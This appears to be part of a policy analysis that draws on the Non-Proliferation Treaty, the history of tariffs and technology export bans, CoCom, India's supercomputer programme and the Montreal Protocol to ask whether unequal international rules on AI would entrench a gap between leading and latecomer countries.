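The world's nuclear arsenals nearly doubled in the treaty's first sixteen years, then shrank to about a third of their 1970 size. Independent estimates put the total at about 38,000 warheads in 1970, about 70,000 at the 1986 peak, and about 12,000 in 2025. Most of the reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended, together with the retirement of old weapons, so it is hard to know how much Article VI contributed. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and China is expanding its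 arsenal.

Fewer warheads would probably make a nuclear war less destructive, but reductions do not change which countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. A nuclear-weapon state with 300 warheads has the same legal privilege as one with 5,000, and all five such states still have that privilege.

In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice unanimously found an obligation to pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. ICAN's *NGO Statement* (2026), from European partners of a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, interprets this as a duty to achieve a result. The text of Article VI requires only negotiation. Advisory opinions are not binding, and Singh complained that the nuclear-weapon states had all denounced this one.

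In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested dozens of bombs, tried to enforce the duty by bringing cases against the nuclear-armed states. The court dismissed the three that went forward, against Britain, India and Pakistan, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. As a result, no international court has decided whether any of the five has broken Article VI.

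### The promise of peaceful technology

About two dozen treaty members without nuclear weapons run nuclear power plants, including Japan, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and Mexico. The United Arab Emirates went from no reactors to four between 2020 and 2024 under a contract with a South Korean company worth about $20 billion. Most of these countries are rich or middle-income, and Africa's only operating nuclear power station is in South Africa.

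Aid is on a much smaller scale. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme helps countries use nuclear science in cancer treatment, farming and water management. In the early 2020s, the target for its main fund was roughly €90 million a year for nearly 150 countries and territories, or about €600,000 each if divided equally. That can pay for training and equipment, but a large reactor costs several billion euros.

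The treaty is not the only reason countries lack nuclear power. Nuclear plants are expensive, and a small electricity grid cannot easily handle a large one. Australia and Denmark could afford nuclear power plants but have chosen not to build them, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023. These examples also suggest that a country can prosper without nuclear power, so claim 2, that the denied technology matters for development, is fairly weak for reactors.

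The complaint is stronger when a supplier refuses to sell. India made its 1974 nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries responded by agreeing on common limits and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group discouraged sales of technology for enriching uranium and for *reprocessing*, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. In 1992 it began requiring buyers, as a general condition of supply, to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. India had never signed the treaty, but the tighter limits also affected treaty members that had kept its rules.

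In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, at American urging. India could import reactors and fuel for its civilian programme while keeping its weapons and opening only part of its nuclear industry to inspection, whereas treaty members without nuclear weapons must open all of theirs. Supporters pointed out that the exemption brought more Indian reactors under inspection and recognised India's record of not spreading weapons technology. But it gave India, which had rejected the treaty, much of the civilian trade that other states had received for joining.

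In May 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement demanded a complete ban on nuclear transfers to countries outside the treaty whose facilities are not under IAEA inspection. It also objected to "undue restrictions" by export-control groups that developing countries cannot freely join. The ban would tighten controls on outsiders, while lifting the restrictions would loosen controls on members. Both changes would restore the treaty's original distinction between countries that accept its obligations and countries that do not.

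India's exemption complicates the charge of entrenchment because it shows that the ranking was not completely fixed. But India improved its position by building the weapon and becoming a country that Washington wanted as a partner. Few latecomers could follow that path, and the treaty existed to discourage it.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Members hold a conference about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference, held in New York over four weeks, ended on 22 May without an agreed document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also ended without one.

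According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major reason the conference failed to agree on a final document was a sentence in the final draft that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. American delegates insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and also objected because the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided there was no consensus and never put the document forward.

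The immediate causes of the three consecutive review conference failures do not fit the idea of a revolt by the have-nots very well. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes each deadlock to a single regional issue, and in two of the three cases a nuclear-weapon state refused the text. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

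The treaty's unequal bargain was still part of the background. Viet said there were difficulties in more than one section of the draft. Global Issues' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, afterwards warned the nuclear-weapon states that they were "simply wrong" to assume others would keep their obligations if the five ignored theirs.

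States also disagreed about peaceful use, mainly about who may make nuclear fuel. In *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna claimed a right to a full national fuel cycle, which would include enrichment, and accused some states of demonising it. The Non-Aligned Movement defended the same right for every country. It also worried that small modular reactors, a newer and more compact design, could bring new conditions that disadvantage developing countries.

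The treaty does not ban enrichment, but Article IV makes the right to peaceful use depend on renouncing weapons, and Article III requires inspections to verify this. Many states wanted the conference to express concern about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Iran and its supporters replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked facilities under inspection. Other countries may have less reason to accept inspection if they conclude that it brings no protection, even if they think Iran was breaking the rules.

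### The defence

Nearly every country has joined the treaty. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, only four more than in 1967, or three more if Israel already had a usable device by then. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s.

Some countries gave up nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent Russia the Soviet weapons left on their territory and joined as non-nuclear states.

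The best argument for signing is that a country that renounces the bomb also gets its neighbours' promise to do so, along with inspectors to check it. Argentina and Brazil had each worried about the other's nuclear programme. In the early 1990s they accepted mutual inspection, and both later joined the treaty. Each avoided the cost and danger of a local arms race, without needing the United States or the other four recognised nuclear powers to disarm first.

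This may explain why so many have-nots accepted a treaty that discriminated against them. Kumar records that the UN General Assembly voted 95 to 4 for the draft in June 1968, with India among the 21 countries that abstained. Graham and Shaw (1998) similarly think that concern about the harm from more nuclear-weapon states contributed to the decision to extend the treaty in 1995. Thomas Graham had led the American effort to secure that extension.

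Defenders also argue that a fairer treaty was not on offer. Mexico, which had no nuclear weapons, said in 1967 that insisting on specific, immediate disarmament measures would amount to opposing any treaty. Canada's delegate quoted this with approval in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. This gave Mexico a reason to sign the treaty, but it did not excuse the nuclear powers for not offering a fairer one.

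Ukraine is the hardest case for the treaty's defenders. Russia, the United States and Britain gave it assurances about its borders in 1994, when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. It is uncertain whether keeping the weapons would have prevented the invasions, because Moscow held the launch codes and Ukraine would have faced heavy costs and international pressure. Other governments may still conclude that the security benefits of giving up a weapon can disappear once the weapon is gone.

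### What one treaty can prove

The NPT shows that an unequal final rule can last for more than fifty years with almost universal membership. It also shows that a promise with no deadline by the leading states can go unfulfilled for just as long without the treaty collapsing. Anyone who proposes a temporary inequality in AI should therefore explain what will end it, and what latecomers can do if the leaders refuse to end it.

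It is much harder to show how many countries would have built the bomb without the treaty. Many signatories did not want one, could not afford one, or relied on an American or Soviet ally. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted to keep the option and stayed out. Comparing members with non-members therefore partly measures what countries already intended. The treaty may well have prevented several arsenals, but Kennedy's forecast is not a reliable estimate of what would have happened without it.

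For claim 4, the record is stronger evidence that the legal divide is permanent than that the divide in who has the weapon is. The list of recognised nuclear-weapon states has not changed since 1967, although which countries have the weapon has changed. The gap in weapons also did not become a general gap in wealth. Japan and South Korea grew rich without nuclear weapons, and North Korea remained poor after building them.

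### Does the comparison fit AI?

The case for comparing AI with nuclear technology is that both have peaceful and military uses and depend on something essential that a few suppliers control. Inspectors can count uranium, and perhaps they could count advanced chips too. Several leaders of AI companies have suggested an international body like the IAEA, and some draft AI treaties borrow from the NPT.

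AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against this approach, partly because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI could be useful in almost any industry. If so, an unequal AI rule might disadvantage latecomers much more than the NPT did, and the example of countries that prospered without reactors would not be very reassuring. This strengthens the have-nots' complaint, provided that the rule limits useful civilian AI and not only a few dangerous systems.

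AI is also harder to contain than nuclear weapons, according to the essay. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and difficult to make. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, but smuggling, rival factories and better algorithms all make chip controls less effective. Controls would then give the leading states only a temporary advantage, which weakens the charge that they entrench a divide.

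Copying widens the difference between nuclear technology and AI. Pakistan obtained stolen European designs for enrichment machines in the 1970s but still needed years to build the machines and produce bomb material. Someone who copies an AI model's weights already has the finished product.

Governments built nuclear weapons and had little reason to sell them, whereas private companies build most leading AI models and make money by giving many people access. That incentive helps latecomers as long as companies are free to sell. It also means a treaty between governments would work only if each government could control its companies, including what they publish and whom they serve abroad.

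The last difference, according to AI Frontiers, is that the value of AI rises more gradually with performance than the value of a nuclear weapon. Even a crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, so what matters most is whether a country has one. A latecomer with an AI model two years behind the best is in a much better position than a country with an unfinished bomb.

The essay allows for one exception, which is that a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage that nobody else could match. It calls this idea ambiguous and unproven, but the idea is central to the case for the strictest AI treaties. If it is real, access to older models would not make up for exclusion from the newest one. A latecomer would then have to ask who could build such a system, who would control it, and whether the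 leading states were bound by the same prohibition.

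## Economic history: did rich countries deny latecomers the means they had used?

The economic complaint is that rich countries deny latecomers the means of becoming prosperous, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty withholds a weapon that countries can prosper without. This complaint goes back to 1841, when the German economist Friedrich List, in *The National System of Political Economy*, accused Britain of building up its factories and shipping behind tariffs and then recommending free trade to everyone else. List wrote that a person who has reached the top "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up" so that nobody can follow.

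List wanted latecomers to protect new industries until they could compete, and then open their markets, because he thought manufacturers without foreign competition became lazy. This is much like a grace period, but he thought protection was a mistake for small states and for countries whose climate he considered unsuited to manufacturing, which excluded much of what is now the Global South.

### Chang's evidence

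Ha-Joon Chang extended List's argument to the whole rich world in a 2002 book, *Kicking Away the Ladder*. A shorter version, Foreign Policy In Focus' *Kicking Away the Ladder*, gives these average tariffs on manufactured imports, in per cent:

| | 1820 | 1875 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 45–55 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| United States | 35–45 | 40–50 | 44 | 14 |
| Germany (Prussia in 1820) | 8–12 | 4–6 | 13 | 26 |
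| Japan | import restrictions | 5 | 30 | no figure |

Britain still had very high tariffs about two generations into its Industrial Revolution, and the United States kept its own until it was the world's largest economy. Germany did not have such high tariffs, and Chang accepts that tariffs mattered less there. Japan's tariff rate was 5% in 1875 because Western powers had imposed treaties that capped its tariffs until 1911.

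Chang's case also includes subsidies and copying. In 1721 the British government raised duties on foreign manufactures, abolished export duties on most of its own, and extended export subsidies to silk products and gunpowder. The United States later gave land and money to railway companies. Switzerland did not let inventors patent chemical processes until 1907, which helped its chemical firms use German ideas without paying. Chang (2002) adds in *The real lesson for developing countries* that the United States did not recognise foreigners' copyrights until 1891, and that German firms sold goods with fake "Made in England" labels.

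From about 1980, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank made many of their loans conditional on lower tariffs, privatisation and similar reforms. By Chang's figures, income per person in developing countries grew by about 3% a year from 1960 to 1980 and about 1.5% a year from 1980 to 2000. Over twenty years, the first rate raises incomes by about 81% and the second by about 35%. Without India and China, which Chang says did not follow the recommended policies, the later rate was 1%.

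This comparison is the weakest part of the argument. The early 1980s also brought high interest rates, falling commodity prices and a debt crisis. Many Latin American governments cut tariffs only after growth had stopped. Growth in developing countries picked up strongly after 2000, although most kept tariffs low.

Chang has a better answer to economists who point out that poor countries have had higher tariffs than rich countries once did. He argues that a factory much less productive than its foreign rivals needs a higher tariff to survive. The United States had tariffs above 40% in the late nineteenth century, when its income per person was already about three-quarters of Britain's. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, India's average tariff was 71% just before the WTO agreement, but its income was about one-fifteenth of the American level. If he is right, a grace period of fixed length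 is also worth less to a country that starts further behind. But Chang does not show that India's tariffs worked, and a higher tariff also costs consumers more.

### Forbidding a policy and denying an input

People who talk about kicking away the ladder often combine two complaints. One is that rich countries forbid latecomers to use *policies* such as tariffs and subsidies. The other is that they deny latecomers *inputs* such as machines, skilled workers and knowledge. Chang's book is mostly about policies, although he also describes how leading countries controlled machinery exports and the movement of skilled workers.

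Treaty limits on policy and refusals to sell technology have different remedies. A government can start paying subsidies on the day a treaty stops forbidding them, but if suppliers refuse to sell a country an essential machine, its government has to find another supplier, smuggle the machine in or learn to make it.

Most AI controls deny countries an input by restricting chips, the machines that make chips, or access to models. A limit on training is closer to forbidding a policy, because a country that already had the chips could start a large training run as soon as the limit ended.

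Patent rules can both forbid copying and withhold knowledge. The WTO's 1995 patent agreement gave the least developed members until 2006 to comply with most of its rules, and WTO members have since extended that deadline three times, most recently to 2034. Bangladesh used the exemption to build a large generic medicines industry, but most of the other least developed members had too few chemists and factories to do the same.

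### The objections

Douglas Irwin (2004), in a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, objected first that Chang studied only countries that became rich. Chang found that nearly all of them had protected their industries. Irwin compared him to a doctor who finds that some long-lived people smoked but never checks how many short-lived people did. Many countries that protected their industries stayed poor, including several that tried to replace imports with local products in the 1950s and 1960s.

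Irwin also denied that Chang had shown that protection made countries rich. The United States had widespread literacy and land ownership, fairly secure property and a huge domestic market with no internal tariffs, so it might have grown rich despite its trade policy. Irwin cited Stephen Broadberry's finding that the United States overtook Britain in income per person largely through productivity in services, which tariffs on manufactures did not protect.

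Governments may have set some of these high tariffs to raise money rather than to help factories. Juhász and Steinwender (2023), in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, a survey of research on the nineteenth century, report that tariffs supplied about 90% of American government revenue until the Civil War.

These objections refute Chang's claim that promoting new industries was "the key" to development in most countries, but they do not show that the policy was useless. They also do not rebut the charge of hypocrisy, because a government can be hypocritical about a policy even if that policy never helped it much.

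*A Quantitative Failure* (Cambridge Political Affairs, 2025), another critique, points out that Britain remained an industrial power after it dropped its tariffs. But this is consistent with List's theory that a country needs protection while it is catching up, because Britain was ahead.

Irwin's last objection is that nobody had really taken the policies away. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty before 1995, allowed developing countries to protect selected industries. This is a good point about the decades when most of them did so. It is less convincing for the period since 1995, because WTO rules prohibit two methods that South Korea and Taiwan had used. Governments may not make foreign investors buy local parts, and only the poorest members may subsidize exports.

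### Studies with better comparisons

To find out whether protection causes growth, economists look for cases in which industries were protected for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The best-known case is Napoleon's blockade of British trade. It largely closed the usual routes across the Channel and the North Sea, but smugglers could still bring British goods in through southern Europe. Northern France therefore became much better protected than the south, for reasons that had little to do with its cotton industry's prospects.

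Juhász (2015) compared French regions before and after the blockade. Machine spinning of cotton was new, and French yarn could not at first compete with British yarn. Spinning capacity in the French Empire roughly quadrupled during the blockade, and it grew more where trade with Britain had become harder. Decades later, the better-protected regions still had more spinning, more productive spinning firms and higher industrial output per person. The advantage in industrial output lasted until about 1860.

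This is good evidence that temporary protection can start an industry, but it does not show that France as a whole gained, since French buyers paid more for yarn in the meantime. France also restricted cotton imports for decades after the war, so its spinners were still protected from British competition. The cotton industry that the blockade produced survived but did not catch up with Britain's. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, notes that French mills had far fewer spindles per worker than British ones, a sign of low productivity.

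A century later, the First World War gave Chinese cotton mills a similar opportunity by cutting off British cloth. Juhász and Steinwender describe a study by Liu (2020) that compared Chinese counties that had been more and less exposed to imports. The better-protected counties showed little extra growth until the war was over, probably because the French could build the simple early spinning machines themselves, whereas Chinese mills needed much more advanced machines from Britain, which the war had also cut off.

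Japan, by contrast, could not raise its tariffs above 5% until 1911, but it could buy British machines. The government equipped model cotton mills with them, hired hundreds of foreign engineers and teachers, and subsidised shipping. Japan industrialised despite the limit on its tariffs. The comparison with China suggests that losing an input, such as machines, can hurt more than losing a policy, such as tariffs. It is not proof, because Japan differed from China in many other ways, including having a more effective government.

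From 1973 to 1979, South Korea's government directed cheap credit to six heavy industries, including steel, shipbuilding and electronics. The economist Nathan Lane compared them with other Korean manufacturing industries before, during and after the programme. The comparison is more reliable because political events helped determine when the programme began and ended. The government acted partly out of fear for its defence after the United States had withdrawn about 20,000 soldiers, and the programme wound down after the president's assassination. Lane found that the chosen industries grew faster and became stronger exporters, and that these gains lasted after the support ended. Industries that bought their products also benefited.

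Lane's method compares the favoured industries with the others. Part of the difference could come from harm to the others, which had to compete for the remaining credit. The method also cannot show what the programme would have achieved without foreign technology. Korea's first large steelworks, for example, relied on Japanese engineers and equipment. A country under export controls could copy the Korean subsidies and still lack that help.

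*The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a survey by Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, finds this newer research more favourable to government support than the older research. Many older studies found that the industries that got the most help grew slowly. But governments often rescue failing industries, so the slow growth may have prompted the help. The survey also reports that rich countries use industrial policy more than poor ones do today, which supports the complaint about hypocrisy better than any evidence from the nineteenth century.

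The newer studies have not solved Irwin's selection problem. Researchers have written far more about France and South Korea than about countries whose programmes failed, and Juhász and Steinwender call for more work on the failures. They conclude that it is still an open question how much of nineteenth-century industrialisation was due to government policy.

### Britain's ban on machines and emigrating workers

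Besides preaching free trade, Britain passed a series of laws, mostly from 1718 to the 1780s, that barred skilled workers from taking their trades abroad and banned the export of textile machines and many other tools (Jeremy, 1977, *Damming the Flood*). Parliament lifted the restrictions on workers in the mid-1820s and the ban on machinery in 1843.

People evaded the bans from the beginning. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of Anglo-French rivalry, describes how France kept obtaining British workers and machines throughout the eighteenth century. *A History of Western Society*, a textbook, gives the example of William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter who, like many other workers, left illegally, and who built spinning machines in what is now Belgium. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's summary of Jeremy's article, says that smugglers loaded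 heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against being caught.

The delay was therefore fairly short, roughly fifteen to twenty years. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769. A German merchant had a copy running near Düsseldorf by about 1784, and Samuel Slater, who had memorised the design as an apprentice, started one in Rhode Island in 1790. The ban cannot account for all of the delay, because the machines were hard to run without experienced workers and most places had no factories where workers could learn.

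British machine makers lost sales because of the export ban. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, many industrialists opposed it for that reason and because they expected it to make other countries develop their own machines. By the 1840s France, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States all had machine makers. It is hard to tell how many of them got started because of the ban, since British workers and stolen designs had also helped them. The policy had also become contradictory, because after the mid-1820s a mechanic could legally move to Belgium and build the machines that Britain would not export.

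The period after 1843 is more useful for assessing claim 3, that the rule keeps the gap open. Britain sold textile machinery freely for the next seventy years, and Chinese mills still depended on British machines in 1914. Britain's lead over China in machine building therefore lasted without any rule to protect it.

### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales of military and dual-use technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The lists included computers, telecommunications equipment and advanced machine tools. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, compares this record with today's controls on China.

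No one knows exactly how far CoCom held the Soviet Union back. The head of the Pentagon's export control effort estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of 2–5 years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the people who produced them had a reason to argue for stricter controls. Philip Hanson, an independent historian, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

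By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to get around Western export controls by stealing foreign technology. Western companies sold some of it willingly. In the best-known case, a Japanese and a Norwegian firm supplied computer-controlled milling machines that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers.

Yet *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it could not make good use of what it obtained. Installing a new process put factory managers' production quotas at risk. By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, the West had newer technology. Managers at one chemical plant made the British supplier expand an instruction to open a valve until it specified using both hands, which way to turn the valve and how many times.

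The controls did encourage domestic production, but it relied on foreign designs. The Soviet bloc built its own large computers from the early 1970s, and the main series copied a line that IBM had announced in 1964. Copying saved design work but kept the Soviet Union behind IBM.

CoCom also hurt its members. In 1987 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that American national security export controls had cost the economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The $9.3 billion was roughly 0.2% of national income, and whether the controls were worth it depends on whether they really produced several years of military advantage. Washington also angered its allies by trying to apply American rules to their companies.

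### India's supercomputers

India's case most closely resembles that of a latecomer in AI, because India was poor and not the main target of a military rivalry. In the mid-1980s it asked to buy an American Cray supercomputer, which it said it needed to forecast the monsoon. As The Cairo Review recounts, the Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. After years of argument, the Commerce Department approved a mid-powered Cray in 1987, with one processor instead of the two India had wanted.

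India received this machine in the late 1980s, so the denial was partial and lasted only a few years. But the government had learned that it could not count on getting the next licence. In 1988 it set up a research centre, C-DAC, with a budget of roughly 300 million rupees (then about $20 million) over three years. The centre finished its first supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

Its engineers connected many cheap processors to share a large calculation, instead of trying to build one as fast as Cray's. This worked well for some problems and badly for others, and programmers had to rewrite their software to use it. India later built a series of faster machines and sold a few abroad. By then the American limits were losing much of their force anyway, because ordinary computers kept getting faster, and Washington had to raise the limits repeatedly during the 1990s.

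The denial did spur domestic production, and fairly cheaply. But the PARAM 8000 used processors from a British company, and a much faster 1998 model used ones from the American company Sun. India had learned to build supercomputers but not the chips inside them. AI chip controls are harder to escape this way because they restrict the processor itself. A country could still connect weaker, unrestricted chips, but it would need more of them and more electricity to run them.

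### When denial delayed catch-up, and when it failed

Denial worked best when the latecomer could neither make the input nor buy it elsewhere. This held back Chinese cotton mills for most of a world war. Denial worked badly when the knowledge could travel in one person's head, as it did from Lancashire to Belgium, or when a cheaper component was good enough, as in India. AI resembles both cases, because model weights are even easier to copy than a spinning machine, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. China is responding to American controls by trying to make these chips itself, an option that few other latecomers have.

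The history only partly supports the critics on claim 3. Denying countries an input held them back when they already had most of the other things they needed. Lifting CoCom's controls might have helped the Soviet Union for a few years, but it would not have changed how Soviet factories worked. Similarly, AI chip controls probably do the most harm to latecomers that already have the electricity and engineers to use the chips.

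The evidence for claim 4, that the gap will last under the rule, is weaker. Britain's ban did not keep France, Belgium or the United States from industrialising, and India had its own supercomputers within about four years of receiving the American licence. In these cases denial prolonged the leader's advantage by between a few years and perhaps two decades. Nuclear exporters also delayed some weapons programmes without stopping them.

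These precedents are only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, Irwin's objection to Chang applies here too, because the cases historians remember involve large or well-educated countries that got around the restrictions. A small country that gave up after a refusal would leave little record. Second, the effect of a delay depends on how fast the technology is moving. Spinning machines improved over decades, so a country fifteen years late could still enter the industry. A five-year delay in AI might do much more harm, but these precedents can't show whether it would.

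The two cotton industries also suggest that a grace period for training AI models would need to include access to chips. French spinners were able to use roughly a decade of shelter from competition because they could build the machines. Chinese mill owners had about four years of shelter and no machines, and developing countries would be in a similar position if they were given a grace period without access to chips.

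## The ozone record: what a ten-year delay did for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of a treaty with a grace period for developing countries. It gave them extra time and continued access to the restricted chemicals. The treaty controls chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs were cheap, stable and safe to handle, but they thin the ozone layer, which leads to more skin cancer and cataracts.

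The protocol first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Its members later tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996, with small exemptions, while developing countries had until 2010. The ten-year delay became a fourteen-year gap because rich countries brought their deadline forward.

### The terms of Article 5

The delay comes from Article 5 of the protocol. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year, either when it joined or at some later time before 1999. The calculation gives more weight to chemicals that destroy more ozone. The 0.3-kilogram test measured something directly connected with the harm, unlike the American chip rule of January 2025.

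The same 0.3 kilograms per person also capped a country's annual use during the delay, but this hardly limited a large, poor country. China had about 1.13 billion people in 1990, so it could have used roughly 340,000 tonnes a year, close to a third of what the whole world used in 1986.

Under paragraph 4, a developing country that could not get enough of the chemicals during its delay could report the shortage, and the other members then had to decide how to respond. Factories in rich countries could also keep making a limited amount for export after their own phase-out.

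Under paragraph 5, which members added in 1990, developing countries' compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and of technology transfer from rich countries. Under paragraph 6, a country that has taken "all practicable steps" but cannot comply because this help was inadequate may notify the treaty's secretariat. The members must consider the case at their next meeting, and until then nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country.

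This does not release a country automatically, since the other members decide what happens next. But it is much more than the have-nots got from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they must meet their obligations even if disarmament talks make no progress.

### Why China and India held back

The original 1987 treaty offered developing countries the ten-year delay and a vague promise of help. It also barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that imported its CFCs had a good reason to join.

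DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that this offer was not enough. Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined before the members met in London in June 1990. China and India could make their own CFCs, so the trade ban put little pressure on them, and they might have supplied other countries that stayed out. According to one forecast, the two would account for a third of the world's CFC use by 2008.

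The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) reports that India worried about depending on rich countries for the new technology, while the prospect of money attracted China.

The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra costs of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Developing and rich countries each have seven seats on the fund's board, and a vote passes only with a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and almost all other developing countries followed.

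The timing is strong evidence that the fund mattered, but the pattern is a little less consistent than DeSombre suggests. DeSombre lists Brazil among the countries that joined after the London meeting, but *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, a 2025 paper by Andersen, Hu and colleagues from the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, says Brazil joined in March 1990, three months before it. Ghana had ratified in July 1989. So the original offer persuaded some countries, although they may have expected the money to come.

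By early 1999 rich countries had paid about $847 million into the fund. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023.

### What countries did with the extra time

Developing countries faced no binding limit on CFCs until July 1999, when they had to freeze their use at the average for 1995 to 1997. Until then they could legally use more, and some of the largest producers did. CFCs were still cheap and useful, and using more in those three years raised the limit that would apply from 1999. Governments could also expect the fund to pay for replacing whatever they built.

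In 1996 China asked the fund to pay for converting one plant that made halons, fire-fighting chemicals that are especially harmful to ozone, while it was building other halon plants. The fund's board refused such requests and stopped paying to convert or close plants built after August 1995. By 1999 China was making about 90% of the world's halons.

Companies from rich countries also set up joint ventures in developing countries, where they could keep making the chemicals. Smugglers took CFCs from developing countries into rich ones. A US tax on CFCs reached $5.35 a pound in 1995, and converting a car's air conditioner to a new refrigerant cost between $200 and $800, so garages had a reason to buy illegal supplies. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of smuggled goods. The delay was only part of the cause of this smuggling, because much of the illegal supply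 apparently came from Russia, which did not qualify for the delay.

DeSombre considered smuggling tolerable because the treaty could not have existed without the delay, but in 2000 was unsure whether the big developing countries would really give up ozone-depleting substances. They largely did, and the world has now phased out 99.5% of these substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The worst known lapse came to light in 2018, when scientists reported unexpected emissions of one CFC. British investigators traced the emissions to illegal production in China.

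### Why nobody can separate the delay from the fund

The fund began work eight years before the first CFC limit on developing countries took effect, so hardly any of them had to meet a limit without the fund's help. The delay existed without the fund only from 1987 to 1990. Those years provide evidence about which countries were willing to join, but not about which could have complied, and even then countries faced the threat of losing trade if they stayed out.

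Russia, which had neither the ten-year delay nor a claim on the Multilateral Fund, missed the 1996 deadline and needed more time. This is consistent with the idea that countries needed help, but it doesn't show whether they needed the delay or the money, and Russia's economy was also collapsing at the time. Mexico and Venezuela aimed for the rich countries' schedule and partly kept to it, which suggests that some countries with access to the fund didn't need all of the delay.

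The delay's most plausible benefit was that poor countries could wait for substitutes to improve and get cheaper. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN's environment programme, gave this as one reason for it. Many early substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. If developing countries had switched at the same time as rich ones, the fund would probably have had to pay more for each factory. But several countries expanded production while they waited, which left more to replace, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

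### What removed the grievance

The most obvious difference from the nuclear treaty is that every country ended up under the same rule. Apart from a few agreed exemptions, the limit on CFCs is zero in both the United States and India, and rich countries had to reach it first. They had already had decades of cheap refrigeration, but no country reserved for itself a permanent right to make CFCs.

The final rules are slightly unequal for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals, but most of the differences favour developing countries. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members agreed in Kigali to cut them too. *I Beg to Differ* (Biniaz, 2017) describes five groups of countries with different schedules. Most rich countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. Ten others, including India,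 Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, have until 2047 to cut by 85%. These ten put themselves forward, and the rest accepted them without formal criteria.

Substitutes mattered just as much, because people wanted cold food and cool rooms and did not care which chemical provided them. Good replacements did not yet exist in 1987, though people often assume they did. DuPont, the leading American producer, had stopped looking for them around 1980 and started again in 1986, when international limits seemed likely. The limits guaranteed customers for whatever replaced CFCs, which made the research worth paying for. In 1988 DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for uses such as electronics and food packaging.

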